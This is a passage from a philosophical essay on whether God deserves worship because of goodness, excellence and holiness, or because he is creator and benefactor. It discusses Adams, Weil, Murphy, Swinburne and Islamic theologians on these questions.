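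Adams also agrees with Mill that we must test claims about God against our moral judgement. He says that a theory of goodness should not make us revise our most confident ethical beliefs too much, and that ethical sensibility should partly control theology. He would therefore have to give up any account of God that implied cruelty was excellent. How we could know that a particular being is good is a separate problem.

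The philosopher Susan Wolf finds it baffling that things could be good by resembling God. Adams says that a good meal resembles God, but admits it is not easy to see how. He replies that we already see some kinship between a fine meal and a fine performance of Bach's Brandenburg Concertos, though we can't say exactly how they are alike. If they are alike because both resemble something far beyond our understanding, we should expect the resemblance to be hard to describe. His reply is consistent, but it gives people who don't already find his theory attractive little reason to believe it.

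Martha Nussbaum agrees with Adams about so much in ethics that she suspects his ethical conclusions rest mostly on ordinary moral judgement and little on the transcendent Good. Adams answers that the transcendent Good is meant mainly to explain what goodness is, not to help us find it.

### Why worship Goodness itself?

Bayne and Nagasawa question whether Adams's theory can explain why we ought to worship God. They doubt that the theory is coherent, since God is supposed to be an individual and goodness seems to be a property, which many individuals can share. But they set this doubt aside and say that although we ought to recognise the goodness of good things, it does not follow that we ought to worship Goodness itself.

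Adams can answer part of this. His God is a loving person who is also the standard of excellence, so worshipping him is not like worshipping an abstraction such as triangularity. And if excellence is whatever deserves love and admiration, the being that everything excellent resembles should deserve them most. This makes boundless admiration fitting but does not establish a duty, which is what Bayne and Nagasawa were asking about. It also leaves open whether boundless admiration amounts to worship.

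In *Monotheism, Worship, and the Good*, Adams (2025) bases an account of worship on the fact that people often cannot do anything about what matters most to them. When a friend dies, a funeral cannot bring the friend back, but it lets the mourners express what they care about. Adams thinks that what we stand for symbolically contributes to the moral quality of our lives, as our achievements do. A dog can like being treated gently, but without symbols it cannot be in favour of gentleness everywhere. People can, although in practice we promote only small pieces of the good. Adams thinks that in worship, believers can be for the Good as a whole. The Kaddish, the Jewish prayer most closely associated with mourning, for example, contains little about death and consists mostly of praise of God.

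On this account, the helplessness of worshippers gives them a reason to worship that has nothing to do with pleasing someone stronger. Adams warns that symbols must not replace what people could do. If you loudly support a presidential candidate but won't give her campaign a dollar when you could easily afford more, your support is questionable.

A critic could object that people can express loyalty to the Good without worshipping anyone. People do this at many secular funerals. Adams's account explains what worship adds to the life of someone who already believes that the Good is a person, but it is less helpful to someone who wonders whether it could be one.

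### The king and the idol

Adams also explains why so much worship looks like homage to power. Before the twelfth century, the English word "worship" meant high rank, or the honour that someone of rank deserved, and for much of history people have modelled their relation to God on their relation to chieftains and kings. Adams thinks a God modelled on kings is too small. Kings insist on flattery and deference because they are vulnerable to their subjects, who sometimes kill them. The God of monotheism has nothing to fear from us and needs nothing we could give him. In Psalm 50, God says that he would not tell us if he were hungry, because the whole world is his. Adams argues that such a God could want something from us only because he cares about us. Accordingly, in the book of Amos, God rejects sacrifices and songs and demands justice.

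The kingly model survived these criticisms. Descartes wrote that we blame a person who could have prevented an evil and did not, but we have no right to complain to God, whose power over the universe is absolute and free. Even Leibniz thought that the beauty of a palace can sometimes matter more than the convenience of the servants. Adams believes that such assumptions came from societies in which everything served the people at the top, and that they help explain why evil troubled theologians less before the eighteenth century than after. Mansel's picture of a governor with unlimited authority over his creatures is open to the same criticism.

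Simone Weil, a French philosopher writing during the Second World War, went further. She held that knowing God only as power, and not as good, is idolatry, and that it then makes no difference whether people have one god or several. For Weil, the essential truth about God is that he is good, and we should recognise only one God because the Good is one. She also thought God holds back from using all his power, and that a religion is false if its god commands wherever he can.

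Weil's charge of idolatry is about why people worship, so it can apply even to those who pray to the right God. One way to understand the charge is to imagine that a worshipper learns of a second being, stronger than God and wicked. If she would transfer her devotion to it, she was worshipping strength all along. Geach would say that no being could be stronger than the source of everything, but that would not change the worshipper's reason. Bayne and Nagasawa similarly say that worshipping God for his power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism".

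People can praise God's might without failing Weil's test. Many believers praise it because they think it belongs to someone good, and they would not follow the same power in someone who wasn't. Weil also accused the Israelites of worshipping God mainly as power until their exile in Babylon. But Amos preached long before the exile, and his demand for justice, which Adams quotes, is hard to reconcile with her accusation.

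### Blaming the God one worships

If only a good being deserves worship, a worshipper has a problem when their god seems to have done wrong. This happens often. Hunt (2023), in *It Cannot Be Fitting to Blame God*, cites a study in which 62 per cent of people said they were sometimes angry at God. Wallace (2025), in *Can I Both Blame and Worship God?*, begins with a story, probably invented, in which Saint Teresa of Ávila falls off a donkey into the mud and asks God why he let it happen. God tells her that this is how he treats his friends, and she replies that it is no wonder he has so few.

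On Wallace's account of blame, which he takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, to blame someone is to feel resentment or indignation at the ill will their action seems to express, while gratitude responds to good will. Following Adams, Wallace thinks that worship includes admiration, gratitude, and standing symbolically with the one worshipped. If he is right, one cannot consistently blame God and thank him for the same treatment, so it seems one cannot consistently blame and worship him either.

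His solution is an unusual kind of worship in which anger replaces gratitude, while admiration and loyalty remain. When we blame people, we usually hope that they are capable of better, or at least that they can explain themselves, and Job accuses God in the same spirit. Wallace quotes the philosopher Eleonore Stump, who says Job chooses "the side of goodness" over the side of power, even if power turns out to be God's side. She thinks this brings him closer to God, whereas his friends simply defer to the ruler of the universe.

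Saint Paul asks what right a human being has to talk back to God, since a pot does not ask the potter why he made it as he did. Wallace does not think that making us exempts God from blame, because people can rightly blame their parents. He finds a better objection to blaming God in what believers themselves accept. Someone who believes that God is perfectly good ought to conclude that God had a good reason for whatever he allowed, even if she cannot imagine it. If she still believes that God has wronged her, she holds a belief that by her own standards she should not hold. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and Wallace compares it to trusting your calculation of a tip when you know you are drunk.

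Wallace accepts that blaming God may be irrational in this way, but he thinks it is sometimes the best a limited, emotional creature can do. Anger can be a way to stand with victims, and with God's goodness, when the suffering makes no sense. He adds that a philosopher's explanation of evil may not satisfy someone who feels abandoned by God, because she wants an explanation from God himself. He admits that some readers may instead conclude that a God who sometimes leaves people nothing better to do than be angry with him is not worth worshipping.

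Hunt argues that blaming God is never fitting, because blame aims to improve the character of the person blamed. In his example, Winnow steals her neighbour Finn's mail, and Finn confronts her. If she comes to see that stealing is wrong and would now be ashamed to do it, his blame should fade. If she stops only because she realises she might get caught, he can fittingly go on blaming her. Hunt thinks this also explains why it is a mistake to blame infants or trees, whose characters blame could not improve. But nearly all theists believe that God's moral character cannot change, so blaming God aims at something impossible.

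Hunt is not troubled by a man so dishonest that he will never reform, because his reform is possible in principle. The dead are a harder case. Philosophers often say that we blame them for the sake of the living, but Hunt suspects that this confuses whether blame is useful with whether it is fitting. He could say the same about Wallace's idea that anger at God signals support for victims.

If God is perfectly good, however, blaming him is already a mistake, for the reason Wallace finds in Paul. Hunt's argument adds something only if God's character could be bad. But if Russell's creator is cruel and can never stop being cruel, Hunt's reasoning implies that it would not be fitting to blame him. Hunt then argues that a being who cannot be blameworthy cannot do wrong. He offers this as a new defence of God, but it also implies that the cruel creator does no wrong. Most people would sooner give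 up the claim that blame must aim at reform than accept that conclusion.

Hunt could reply that we may still judge such a creator to be bad, since his argument rules out only some kinds of moral criticism. That judgment is enough for Mill, who can refuse to worship a being because it is not good, whether or not it makes sense to be angry with it.

Wallace's angry worshipper still admires God because, beneath her anger, she believes he is good. If she became convinced that he had acted with ill will, she would lose her reason to admire him. She could still side with goodness, but that would mean opposing God, as Mill was prepared to do. Stump holds that siding with goodness could never mean opposing God, because his power and goodness cannot conflict, but the two can conflict in any being whose goodness is not guaranteed.

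## The view that excellence or holiness beyond morality grounds worship

Some philosophers agree that power alone does not make a being worthy of worship but doubt that the missing requirement is moral goodness. They appeal to a wider kind of greatness, which may include knowledge, beauty and holiness as well as power. If they are right, a being could deserve worship without having any particular concern for human beings.

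### The greatest possible being

The eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury thought of God as the greatest possible being. Philosophers who follow him say that God has maximal excellence, the greatest possible set of good-making qualities, such as perfect knowledge, power and goodness. Anselm thought people had a duty to worship God because of this greatness. In *Worship-Worthiness and Absolute Perfection*, McCoy (2019) quotes him as calling God "so pre-eminently valuable that people have to worship it". McCoy also cites the philosopher Brian Leftow, who thinks the idea of a perfect God arguably grew out of worship, because monotheists would not think that a lesser being deserved the attitudes they take toward God.

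Bayne and Nagasawa object that we have no duty to worship the many people who know more than we do, have more power or behave better. If a lot of knowledge creates no such duty, it is hard to see why complete knowledge should. Combining knowledge, power and goodness does not seem to create one either. Nor is it clear why the old idea that God has more being, or more reality, than creatures would imply a duty. Their objection concerns only the duty, since they allow that superior knowledge and power might make it reasonable to worship someone.

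In *Reasons for Worship*, Crowe (2007) replied that they had ignored how theists traditionally conceive of God's excellence. Many theologians would indeed deny that God simply has more of the same kind of knowledge people have. But a believer who denies this has to explain what God's knowledge is, and then faces the difficulty Mansel faced about God's goodness.

### A threshold for worship

Gwiazda (2011), in *Worship and threshold obligations*, makes a simpler reply. Even if God's excellence is on the same scale as ours, a duty to worship need not grow steadily with excellence and might arise only above a certain point.

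Excellence could create a duty to worship God without creating one to worship saints or angels, if the duty begins only above a threshold. Suppose a saint scores 10 out of 100 for excellence, an angel 60 and God 100. If the duty were proportional to the score, we would owe the saint a tenth of the worship we owe God, which seems wrong. If the duty begins at 99, we owe God worship and owe the saint and the angel none. The duty could still increase above the threshold, as income tax often does once earnings pass a set amount. Gwiazda similarly allows that a duty to worship could come in degrees once it exists.

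He also gives a reason to expect a threshold. Worship requires awe, and beings below the threshold do not inspire it. This reason is rather weak. A performance of *King Lear* can inspire awe, as Rachels pointed out, so the threshold for awe must be much lower than the threshold for worship.

In *Stumbling on the threshold*, Danaher (2012) grants that thresholds may matter to how we think about obligations but finds a serious flaw in how Gwiazda uses them.

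The tax comparison suggests one reason for doubt. People on low incomes arguably have some reason to contribute to public services, but their own needs outweigh it. The threshold is roughly the income at which those needs no longer do. If worship worked the same way, we would have a weak reason to worship saints, but something else would outweigh it. Most monotheists think we have no such reason. They therefore need a threshold at which a reason to worship first appears, and an explanation of why it appears there.

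It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. McCoy explains that in *Maximal God* (2017), Nagasawa imagines an all-powerful, perfectly good being who knows every truth except one, which may be insignificant. If only complete perfection deserves worship, this being would become worthy of worship on learning the missing fact, which Nagasawa finds absurd. Gwiazda had suggested that such a being might be far below God, or not even comparable to him, despite being greater than any finite being. That may be right, but not knowing one trivial fact does not seem to make that much difference unless it is a sign of some deeper limitation.

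A lower threshold avoids the absurdity, but then more than one being could pass it. McCoy accepts this for the sake of argument. On his account, a being becomes worthy of worship once it surpasses the worshipper by enough. Greater beings deserve more worship, but only a perfect being deserves undivided worship.

### A second perfect being

Bayne and Nagasawa also ask what would follow if there were two maximally excellent beings, God and God*. If excellence creates the duty to worship, we would have to worship both, contrary to the uniqueness thesis. God and God* would also have to worship each other.

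A defender can easily avoid implying that God and God* should worship each other. Rachels pointed out that equals who know their standing cannot worship each other, so the defender can say that excellence makes a being worthy of worship only by those it greatly surpasses. But God and God* would both greatly surpass us, so both would still be worthy of our worship.

Many theists will answer that there could not be two such beings. On one traditional argument, if one of them wanted a leaf to fall and the other wanted it to stay on the tree, at least one would not get its way and so would not be omnipotent. But two perfectly wise beings might never disagree. Bayne and Nagasawa mention another possibility, that one of the excellences is being the ground of every other being. Only one being could have that excellence, since two beings cannot each depend entirely on the other. A believer who gives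 this answer comes close to Geach, who bases his case on God's being the source of everything.

Bayne and Nagasawa think the crucial question is whether it would be obligatory to worship God* if, impossibly, God* existed. They suspect that many theists would say no, which suggests that God's excellence is not what makes worship a duty. Gwiazda replies that he has little idea how to reason about impossible cases. He compares the question to asking whether it would be rational to trade two doughnuts plus two more for five if two plus two equaled both four and five.

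Some impossible suppositions are easier to reason about than this one. Hobbes believed he had squared the circle. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible, but we can still say that his rivals would have been annoyed if he had succeeded. God* seems more like this case, because we only have to imagine another being of a kind the theist has already described.

A theist could also accept that God* would deserve worship and say that the uniqueness thesis holds only where God has no equal. That is consistent, but it makes God's claim to exclusive worship depend on the absence of an equal. People who feel that even a perfect duplicate would have no claim on them may be thinking of what God has done for them, which is a different basis for worship.

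### Otto and the holy

Excellence may seem too tame to explain worship. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), the German theologian Rudolf Otto argued that people had come to use "holy" to mean perfectly good and had lost sight of an older part of its meaning. He called this part the numinous, which is the holy without its moral element. People experience it as a mystery that terrifies them but also fascinates them and makes them want to come closer. The terror includes a sense of one's own nothingness, as when Abraham tells God that he is dust and ashes, and so differs from the ordinary fear of injury.

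Otto used this idea to interpret God's answer to Job. He thought that the ostrich and Leviathan are poor evidence of wise planning, but that they convey something wondrous that no one can understand, and that this gives Job peace. On this reading, God still does not defend his conduct, but he does more than intimidate Job, which is all Hobbes and Russell thought he did. Otto also thought that holiness in developed religions combines the numinous with goodness.

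Holiness and moral goodness may be harder to separate than Otto's definition implies. In Isaiah 6, which Bayne and Nagasawa cite as a classic text on worship, the prophet sees God on a throne while winged creatures call out "Holy, holy, holy". Isaiah cries that he is lost, because he is a man of unclean lips. One of the creatures touches his mouth with a burning coal and tells him his guilt is gone, and he then volunteers to be God's messenger. He is terrified and then drawn in, as Otto would expect, but his terror is partly about his guilt.

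Bayne and Nagasawa consider holiness the most attractive basis for a maximal-excellence account. They suspect that most theists regard holiness as basic, so that it would be something beyond moral perfection even if a being had to be morally perfect to be holy. Theists are unlikely to be troubled if critics find such a quality mysterious. A more serious objection is that creatures can be holy too. Believers describe some people as holy, and many religious traditions include the idea that the faithful become holy. If holiness by itself merited worship, these people would merit it too.

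One answer distinguishes God's holiness from the derivative holiness that other things get from him. Cuneo and Strabbing (2023), in *Wholly Good, Holy God*, give holy water and icons as examples of the derivative kind. Eastern Orthodox Christians respond to icons with awe and reverence, but they reserve worship for God. If only underived holiness merits worship, holy people and objects are compatible with the uniqueness thesis. A theist then has to explain what underived holiness is.

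The philosopher Mark Murphy attempts this in *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021), which Cuneo and Strabbing call the first full-scale philosophical treatment of the subject. Murphy defines Otto's two responses more exactly. The attraction is a desire for union with the holy being, and the repulsion is a sense that one is unfit for that union. To be holy is to have features that make both responses appropriate. Murphy thinks that in God's case these features are perfections such as unlimited power, knowledge and beauty. His account therefore bases holiness on excellence and implies that God* would be as holy as God.

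### Why a perfect being might not care about us

Murphy's most controversial claim, which he defends in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), is that a perfect being need not be committed to human welfare. Miller (2020), in *Mark Murphy. God's Own Ethics*, explains that by moral goodness Murphy means the familiar kind, which involves trying to prevent people from losing wellbeing unless there are reasonable grounds to allow it. Murphy denies that a perfect being must be good in this sense. He also denies that it must be loving, because he thinks its love could not amount to anything more than moral goodness.

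The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. A rational agent must act on a requiring reason unless something strong enough counts against it. A justifying reason makes an action reasonable, but ignoring it is not irrational. For example, the pleasure of learning a new song is a good reason to learn it, but you are not irrational if you don't, even on a free afternoon with nothing better to do.

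Murphy thinks our welfare gives a perfect being only justifying reasons. According to Cuneo and Strabbing, he surveys the main theories of why people have strong reasons to be moral and finds none that would apply to God. On a Hobbesian theory, for example, people should be moral because it is in their interest, but God has nothing to gain from treating us well. Murphy also argues that human beings have no intrinsic value, so a perfect being would not have to care about us for that reason. In *God is Not Best-Acting*, he argues against Swinburne that the moral requirements on created rational beings do not bind God.

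It follows that a perfect being, in Murphy's words, "might, without error, be totally indifferent to us". He uses this to answer the argument that a perfect God would not allow so much suffering. If God had only justifying reasons to prevent the suffering, then his not preventing it is no evidence against his perfection.

But Murphy also holds that a perfect being has requiring reasons not to intend evil, either as an end or as a means. His perfect being could let people suffer but could not torture them for amusement as Russell's creator does.

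Miller raises two doubts without fully endorsing either. If virtues are excellences of character, a perfect being would presumably be perfectly compassionate and just, which makes it harder to believe that it could be indifferent to us. And if God is our perfect parent as well as our creator, our welfare may give him requiring reasons after all, since a good parent does not treat looking for a lost child as optional. Murphy might answer that compassion is an excellence only in creatures who need one another, but compassion seems admirable even in people who need nothing in return.

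### Worship without allegiance

According to McCoy, Murphy thinks a being is worthy of someone's worship only if there is "a massive inequality between that being and that person" in the right kind of value. This value has to take priority over others, such as usefulness. The difference must also be more than one of degree, so that the two beings are not even in competition. Peter Craig was vastly stronger than the little people, but strength is not the kind of value Murphy means.

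This gives the threshold view some of the explanation it lacked. We owe a saint no worship because a saint is better than us only in degree, whereas a perfect being differs from us in kind. The explanation depends on there being such a difference in kind, and people who doubt that there is one will not find the claim much clearer than the threshold.

Murphy separates being worthy of worship from being worthy of allegiance, which can mean either joining someone as an ally or obeying them. Allegiance requires shared aims, and a perfect being need not share ours. Perfection therefore guarantees that God is worthy of worship but not that he is worthy of allegiance. Murphy still believes that God deserves our allegiance, because God loves us, though he did not have to, and has made it possible for us to live in harmony with him. If that good is available and we can reasonably pursue it, we have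 decisive reason to give God our allegiance.

*Owing God Worship* (Murphy 2025) finds little reason to doubt that God is worthy of worship, or even that worship is obligatory, but denies that either amounts to owing God worship. For example, if you promise your sister that you will write to your old teacher, you have a duty to write to the teacher, but you owe it to your sister. If you forget, she is the one you have wronged.

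Murphy argues that we do not owe God worship by nature. If we owe it, we owe it because of a special relationship with God that might not have existed, such as a covenant. He does not think this makes God any less perfect, and he finds it an attractive way to understand how God and human beings are related. Murphy can therefore accept Bayne and Nagasawa's obligation thesis while agreeing with them that excellence alone does not give God a right to demand worship.

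### Whether perfection without goodness attracts

Cuneo and Strabbing doubt that Murphy's account can explain why people are drawn to the holy. Someone who experienced unlimited power and knowledge would probably feel overwhelmed, which might count as a kind of repulsion. But power and knowledge give us no reason to want union with whoever has them. Beauty might, depending on its kind. Deep oceans and high mountains have an austere and terrible beauty that holds our attention, but it is not obvious that wanting to be united with them makes sense.

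They propose instead that God is holy partly because he is perfectly good and loving. This would explain the attraction, since people can hope that God will return their love. It would also explain the repulsion, since people who see such goodness clearly will notice how far short of it they fall. Isaiah's cry about his unclean lips supports this explanation. Rutledge and Wessling (2023), in *God of Holy Love*, also offer a love-based alternative to Murphy's account.

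They also object that Murphy leaves out awe and reverence, which are central to experiences of the holy. People can be in awe of something without wanting to be united with it. In some mystical experiences a person is so awestruck that she stops thinking about herself, so she cannot be thinking that she is unfit for God's presence. Murphy could add awe and reverence to his list without giving up much, and doing so might even help him, since vast power, knowledge and beauty seem more likely to merit awe than a desire for union.

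Murphy also holds that a great gap in value gives the greater being a reason to keep its distance from the lesser one. Union with creatures would be beneath God, just as it would be beneath the tennis champion Roger Federer to play a match against a beginner at a country club. Cuneo and Strabbing reply that the gap alone does not make the lesser being unfit for the greater one's company. It is fitting for a person to put out sugar water for a hummingbird, or for the baseball star Justin Verlander to play in a local charity game. It would be beneath Verlander to join a mediocre minor-league team, but only because that would suggest he was no better than his teammates. If they are right, Murphy has to explain the repulsion in some other way.

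### Whether creatures have value in themselves

In *Worship, Excellence, and Intrinsic Value*, Davison (2025) argues that worship is at its core a fitting response to the excellence of the divine, and that we can understand it in roughly the way we understand fitting responses to excellence in general. In these cases we are often responding to intrinsic value, so Davison has to answer Murphy, who argues that no creature could have intrinsic value.

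If worship and ordinary admiration both respond to intrinsic value, and creatures have some, Bayne and Nagasawa can again ask why creatures do not deserve a little worship. Murphy avoids this question by denying that creatures have intrinsic value. But most people think a child matters in itself, and that its pain is bad whether or not anyone else cares.

If Davison is right about creatures, Murphy's case for an indifferent God also faces a problem. Cuneo and Strabbing sketch a theory on which human beings have great worth because of the capacities that make them persons, and this worth gives others strong reasons to treat them well. On this theory, a perfect being could not be indifferent to us, because a perfectly rational being responds fittingly to reasons.

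### Whether a perfect being can earn praise

Perfection may also make some kinds of praise impossible. Pittard (2021), in *Worship and the Problem of Divine Achievement*, points out that we can admire the actor James Earl Jones's deep voice without giving him credit for it, because he presumably owed it to his vocal cords. Pittard calls praise that gives someone credit "agential." He argues that people earn it only through achievements and, following the philosopher Gwen Bradford, that an achievement must be difficult for the person who does it.

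Pittard once warned a colleague who was about to walk into an open manhole, and neither thought much more about it. In 2007, Wesley Autrey jumped onto the New York subway tracks and lay on top of a man who was having a seizure while a train passed inches above them. If the fall would have been fatal, both Pittard and Autrey saved a life, but only Autrey deserves admiration, because what he did was so hard.

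Nothing seems to be hard for a perfect being, so its generosity would be like that of a billionaire who gives his nephew a mansion to avoid the trouble of selling it. The nephew should be grateful, but his uncle deserves no credit for the gift. Worshippers could still marvel at a perfect God and thank him. But hymns and scriptures often describe God's love as a sacrifice, as if he deserved credit for it too.

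Pittard considers several replies, including Murphy's suggestion to him that God deserves credit for his own nature because it comes from no outside source. Pittard answers that even an uncaused being does not control what its nature is. Another reply is that doing difficult things is an excellence only for limited beings, as skill at gymnastics is, so God is no worse for lacking it. Pittard thinks this understates the problem, because we admire heroes most for their efforts against adversity, and believers usually hold that God deserves the highest praise of every fundamental kind.

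He tentatively proposes that God's love is not part of God's nature. Before creating anything, God could see that the best plan overall was to make free creatures who could harm one another, and to go on loving them when they did. God could also see that this plan would make him suffer, and he could rationally have rejected it. If God wanted to avoid the suffering and overcame that desire, his love was an achievement.

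Murphy also thinks that God did not have to love us, but he thinks God would be just as worthy of worship if he didn't love us. Pittard disagrees, because he thinks God deserves a kind of praise for his love that he would not otherwise deserve. If Pittard is right, even a perfect nature cannot make a being deserve all the admiration that believers give to God.

### Which kind of goodness Murphy rejects

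Murphy denies that worship requires goodness in the sense of an active concern for human welfare. But his view conflicts much less with Mill's, since Mill mainly objected to injustice and cruelty, and Murphy's perfect being cannot intend evil. That being is also good in Adams's sense, because it is supremely excellent. So Murphy mostly replaces benevolence with excellence as the kind of goodness that worship requires.

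Disagreement remains about an indifferent being, such as the one that rearranges planets without caring who dies. Murphy can agree that it deserves no worship if it is merely powerful, but if it is also perfect in knowledge, rationality and beauty, he has to say that worship is fitting, even though trust and obedience may not be.

Whether Murphy is right depends partly on what worship includes. An indifferent but perfect being could merit awe, reverence and praise for its perfections, but not gratitude or loyalty, which Wallace, following Adams, counts as parts of worship. Murphy himself says that such a being would not deserve our allegiance. His argument therefore does not refute someone who thinks worship requires benevolence. She can accept much of it and still conclude that the being he describes is worthy of reverence but not of worship, because she counts as part of worship what he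 assigns to allegiance.

She may also ask what there is to praise in such a being apart from its abilities. Murphy's best answer is probably its beauty, but he would then have to explain why supreme beauty merits worship when the beauty of the Alps merits only admiration.

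## The view that creators and benefactors are owed worship

Many believers worship God at least partly for what he has done, above all for making them and keeping them alive. Robert Merrihew Adams wrote in 1972 that they thank God for their existence "as for an undeserved personal favor". These benefits could explain why worship is a duty, since we can owe a benefactor something that we do not owe to an equally powerful, excellent or holy being who has done nothing for us.

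### Swinburne's argument

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a version of this view in *Faith and Reason* (1981), in a passage that Bayne and Nagasawa quote at length. He argues that we ought to acknowledge the people we meet, and that this is surely a duty when they are our benefactors. How we acknowledge someone, for example with a smile or a handshake, reflects what sort of individual they are and how they are related to us. If there is a God who made the world and keeps it in existence, he is a greater benefactor than anyone else could be, and ordinary gestures would not be enough. Swinburne concludes that worship "is the only response appropriate to God, the source of all being", and that we have a duty to worship such a God if he exists.

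The last step of Swinburne's argument, from thanks to worship, needs the most support. A greater benefactor plausibly deserves greater thanks, but Swinburne has to explain why the source of all being should receive worship, which is different in kind.

### Beings God did not create

Bayne and Nagasawa first consider a being that God did not create. If God's only claim to worship is that he created us, this being would have no duty to worship him, yet they presume most theists would say it did. A theist can answer that such a being is impossible, because God is the ground of everything that could exist. But some theists believe that numbers exist and that God did not create them, and they would have to explain why an uncreated being able to worship could not exist too. Bayne and Nagasawa add that even if an uncreated worshipper is impossible, we can still imagine one and ask what it would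 owe God.

This objection fits awkwardly with their suspicion that many theists would deny any duty to worship God*, the imaginary second perfect being, who did not create us. An uncreated being would be related to God much as we would be to God*. So anyone who thinks we would owe God* no worship has a reason to think the uncreated being would owe God none either, and Swinburne could accept both conclusions. The cases differ in that we would already have a creator to worship and the uncreated being would not. But if a being's excellence were enough to create a duty to worship it, it is hard to see why that difference should matter.

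### Whether creating someone benefits them

We can owe thanks for our existence only if it benefited us, and Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that it did. An act arguably benefits someone only if it leaves them better off than they were or would otherwise have been. If God had not created you, you would not have been worse off, because you would not have existed. Bayne and Nagasawa also argue that if being created benefited people, we would have a reason to create as many people as possible, which most of us would find odd or even perverse.

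They concede in a note that these arguments are not decisive. Most of us think parents could harm a child by bringing it into a life of constant agony, and if creating someone can harm them, it should be able to benefit them too.

Swinburne also has a simpler answer, because his God sustains people as well as creating them. *What is the Best Jewish Account of the Grounds of Worship* (Harris, 2022) quotes a later edition of Swinburne's book, where the duty to worship depends on God having given us "our whole life and all the good things it involves". Food, friendship and another year of life benefit people who already exist, so we can be thankful for them without comparing existence with nonexistence.

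That answer does not work for people whose lives are mostly suffering. Job cursed the day of his birth, and so have many others. If parents deliberately had a child they knew would live in misery, we would call them callous, and Bayne and Nagasawa see no clear reason to judge God differently. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams holds that God is obliged to make every person's life good on the whole, and that he can do so even for those who suffer most by uniting them with himself after death. People who doubt that an afterlife exists, or that it could make up for such suffering, will not accept this. A theist might say instead that creating someone can never harm them, because we cannot compare existence with nonexistence, but by the same reasoning creating someone could never benefit them either.

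Harris shows that Jewish writers have had similar doubts. The Talmud contains a saying that it would have been better for a person not to have been created. Rabbi Ephraim Solomon of Luntshitz (1550–1619) used it to explain why, at the start of the Ten Commandments, God describes himself as the one who brought Israel out of Egypt rather than as their creator. He thought the verse mentions only benefits that oblige people to worship. Other commentators interpret the saying less gloomily, including one reading on which it means only that nobody knows at birth whether a person will turn out to be righteous.

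### From thanks to worship

Bayne and Nagasawa also think this view makes worship too ordinary. We depend on our parents, friends and society, but we do not owe them worship. Even if we depend on God in a deeper way, they say, the view reduces worship to gratitude and leaves out awe, admiration and a sense of the holy. They conclude that creation could be at most part of the reason to worship.

Swinburne could accept this, since he thinks the right way to acknowledge someone depends on what they are like as well as on what they have done. God's gifts might explain why we owe him acknowledgement, and his excellence why that acknowledgement should be worship. Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that combining the two helps, because creating us would add nothing to the perfection of an already perfect God. But creating us does not need to make God more perfect for us to owe him something. A brilliant mathematician's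 pupils owe her something that her other admirers do not, even though teaching them does not make her more brilliant.

Burling (2018), in *Do we owe God worship?*, bases the duty to worship on respect rather than gratitude. As Harris explains the account, worship is the extreme case of the respect we owe to persons. Greater excellence merits greater respect, and only maximal excellence merits the extraordinary kind we call worship. Burling can therefore derive the duty to worship from ordinary morality without implying that we should worship our parents a little. The account also implies that an uncreated being would owe God worship. But Burling needs to show that great enough respect includes praise and devotion, since people can respect a judge enormously without adoring her.

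### Redemption and command

Crowe suggests two other reasons to worship God. One is redemption, which Christians believe God brought about by becoming human in Christ. Crowe follows Thomas Aquinas in treating religion as a part of justice, the virtue of giving others their due. He cites the theologian Lancelot Andrewes (1555–1626), who preached that people should offer God the fullness of their duty at Christmas, when they receive the fullness of his bounty. Unlike creation, redemption benefits people who already exist. Crowe thinks that sharing in God's own life is plainly good for anyone, even someone whose existence was of doubtful value before.

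Jews can say something similar about the Exodus. Harris points out that at the Seder, the ritual meal of Passover, they say they are obliged to thank and praise God for the miracles he performed for their ancestors and for them.

Redemption is a better basis for gratitude than existence alone. But we usually owe less to a rescuer who helped put us in danger, so a believer still has to explain why God made a world whose inhabitants needed redeeming. God also presumably did not have to redeem anyone. Redemption could therefore support a duty of the kind Murphy describes, which comes from a particular history between God and human beings, but it could not show that worship is necessarily a duty.

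Crowe's other reason is that God commands worship. In Deuteronomy, Israel is commanded to love God with all its heart, and to fear and serve him. On one theory of ethics, an act is obligatory simply because God commands it. Crowe also gives an argument that does not need this theory. We ought to promote what is best, and a morally perfect God always wills what is best. So if he commands worship, it must be part of what is best, and we ought to worship him.

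In *The grounds of worship again*, Bayne and Nagasawa (2007) found neither of Crowe's proposals persuasive. According to Harris, they think it odd, even perverse, to base worship on an order. Attitudes such as love and admiration are not usually under our control, and worshippers seem to respond to God himself rather than to his instructions.

Harris answers that many Jews do both. Someone may pray with a full heart after the birth of a child, and on a busy day hurry through the afternoon prayer because it is compulsory. Harris favours the account of the twentieth-century rabbi Joseph B. Soloveitchik, who held that without God's command we would not be allowed to pray. In Soloveitchik's view, it would be brazen for a mortal, who is here today and in the grave tomorrow, to approach the supreme king and ask him for things. Harris adds that the duty to pray may be religious rather than moral,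 like the duty to eat unleavened bread at Passover.

A command might explain why someone must worship, but not why the commander deserves worship. Russell's cruel creator could give the same command. Crowe's second argument excludes such a creator by assuming that God is perfectly good. But if God commands worship because it is best, something other than the command must make it best.

### Whether reason obliges us to thank a benefactor

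Medieval Muslim theologians also asked why anyone should obey God's commands. Zysow (2008) points out in *Two Theories of the Obligation to Obey God's Commands* that the Qur'an tells people to obey God, but this leaves the question of why they should obey that command. The Ash'arites, a leading school of Sunni theology, held that no moral order exists apart from revelation. In their view, God's commands create our obligations, and the threat of punishment after death makes them binding. The Mu'tazilites, an older school, thought that reason alone shows us some of our duties, including a duty to thank our benefactors.

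According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.3, "Revelation and Reason"*, the Mu'tazilite 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) held that every sane adult knows it is evil to be ungrateful to a benefactor. Opponents of the Mu'tazilites replied that people disagree widely about the principles everyone supposedly knows.

Scholars have often described the Mu'tazilites as rationalists and the Ash'arites as literalists, a contrast that Bouhafa (2021), in *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam*, considers unfair to the complexity of their theories. The Ash'arite Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) illustrates this complexity. Erlwein (2021) explains in *The Moral Obligation to Worship God Alone* that al-Razi thought people should worship only God because God deserves gratitude for providing for them, but that the obligation to do so arises with God's decree. On this view, gratitude can explain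 why worship is fitting even if only a command can make it a duty.

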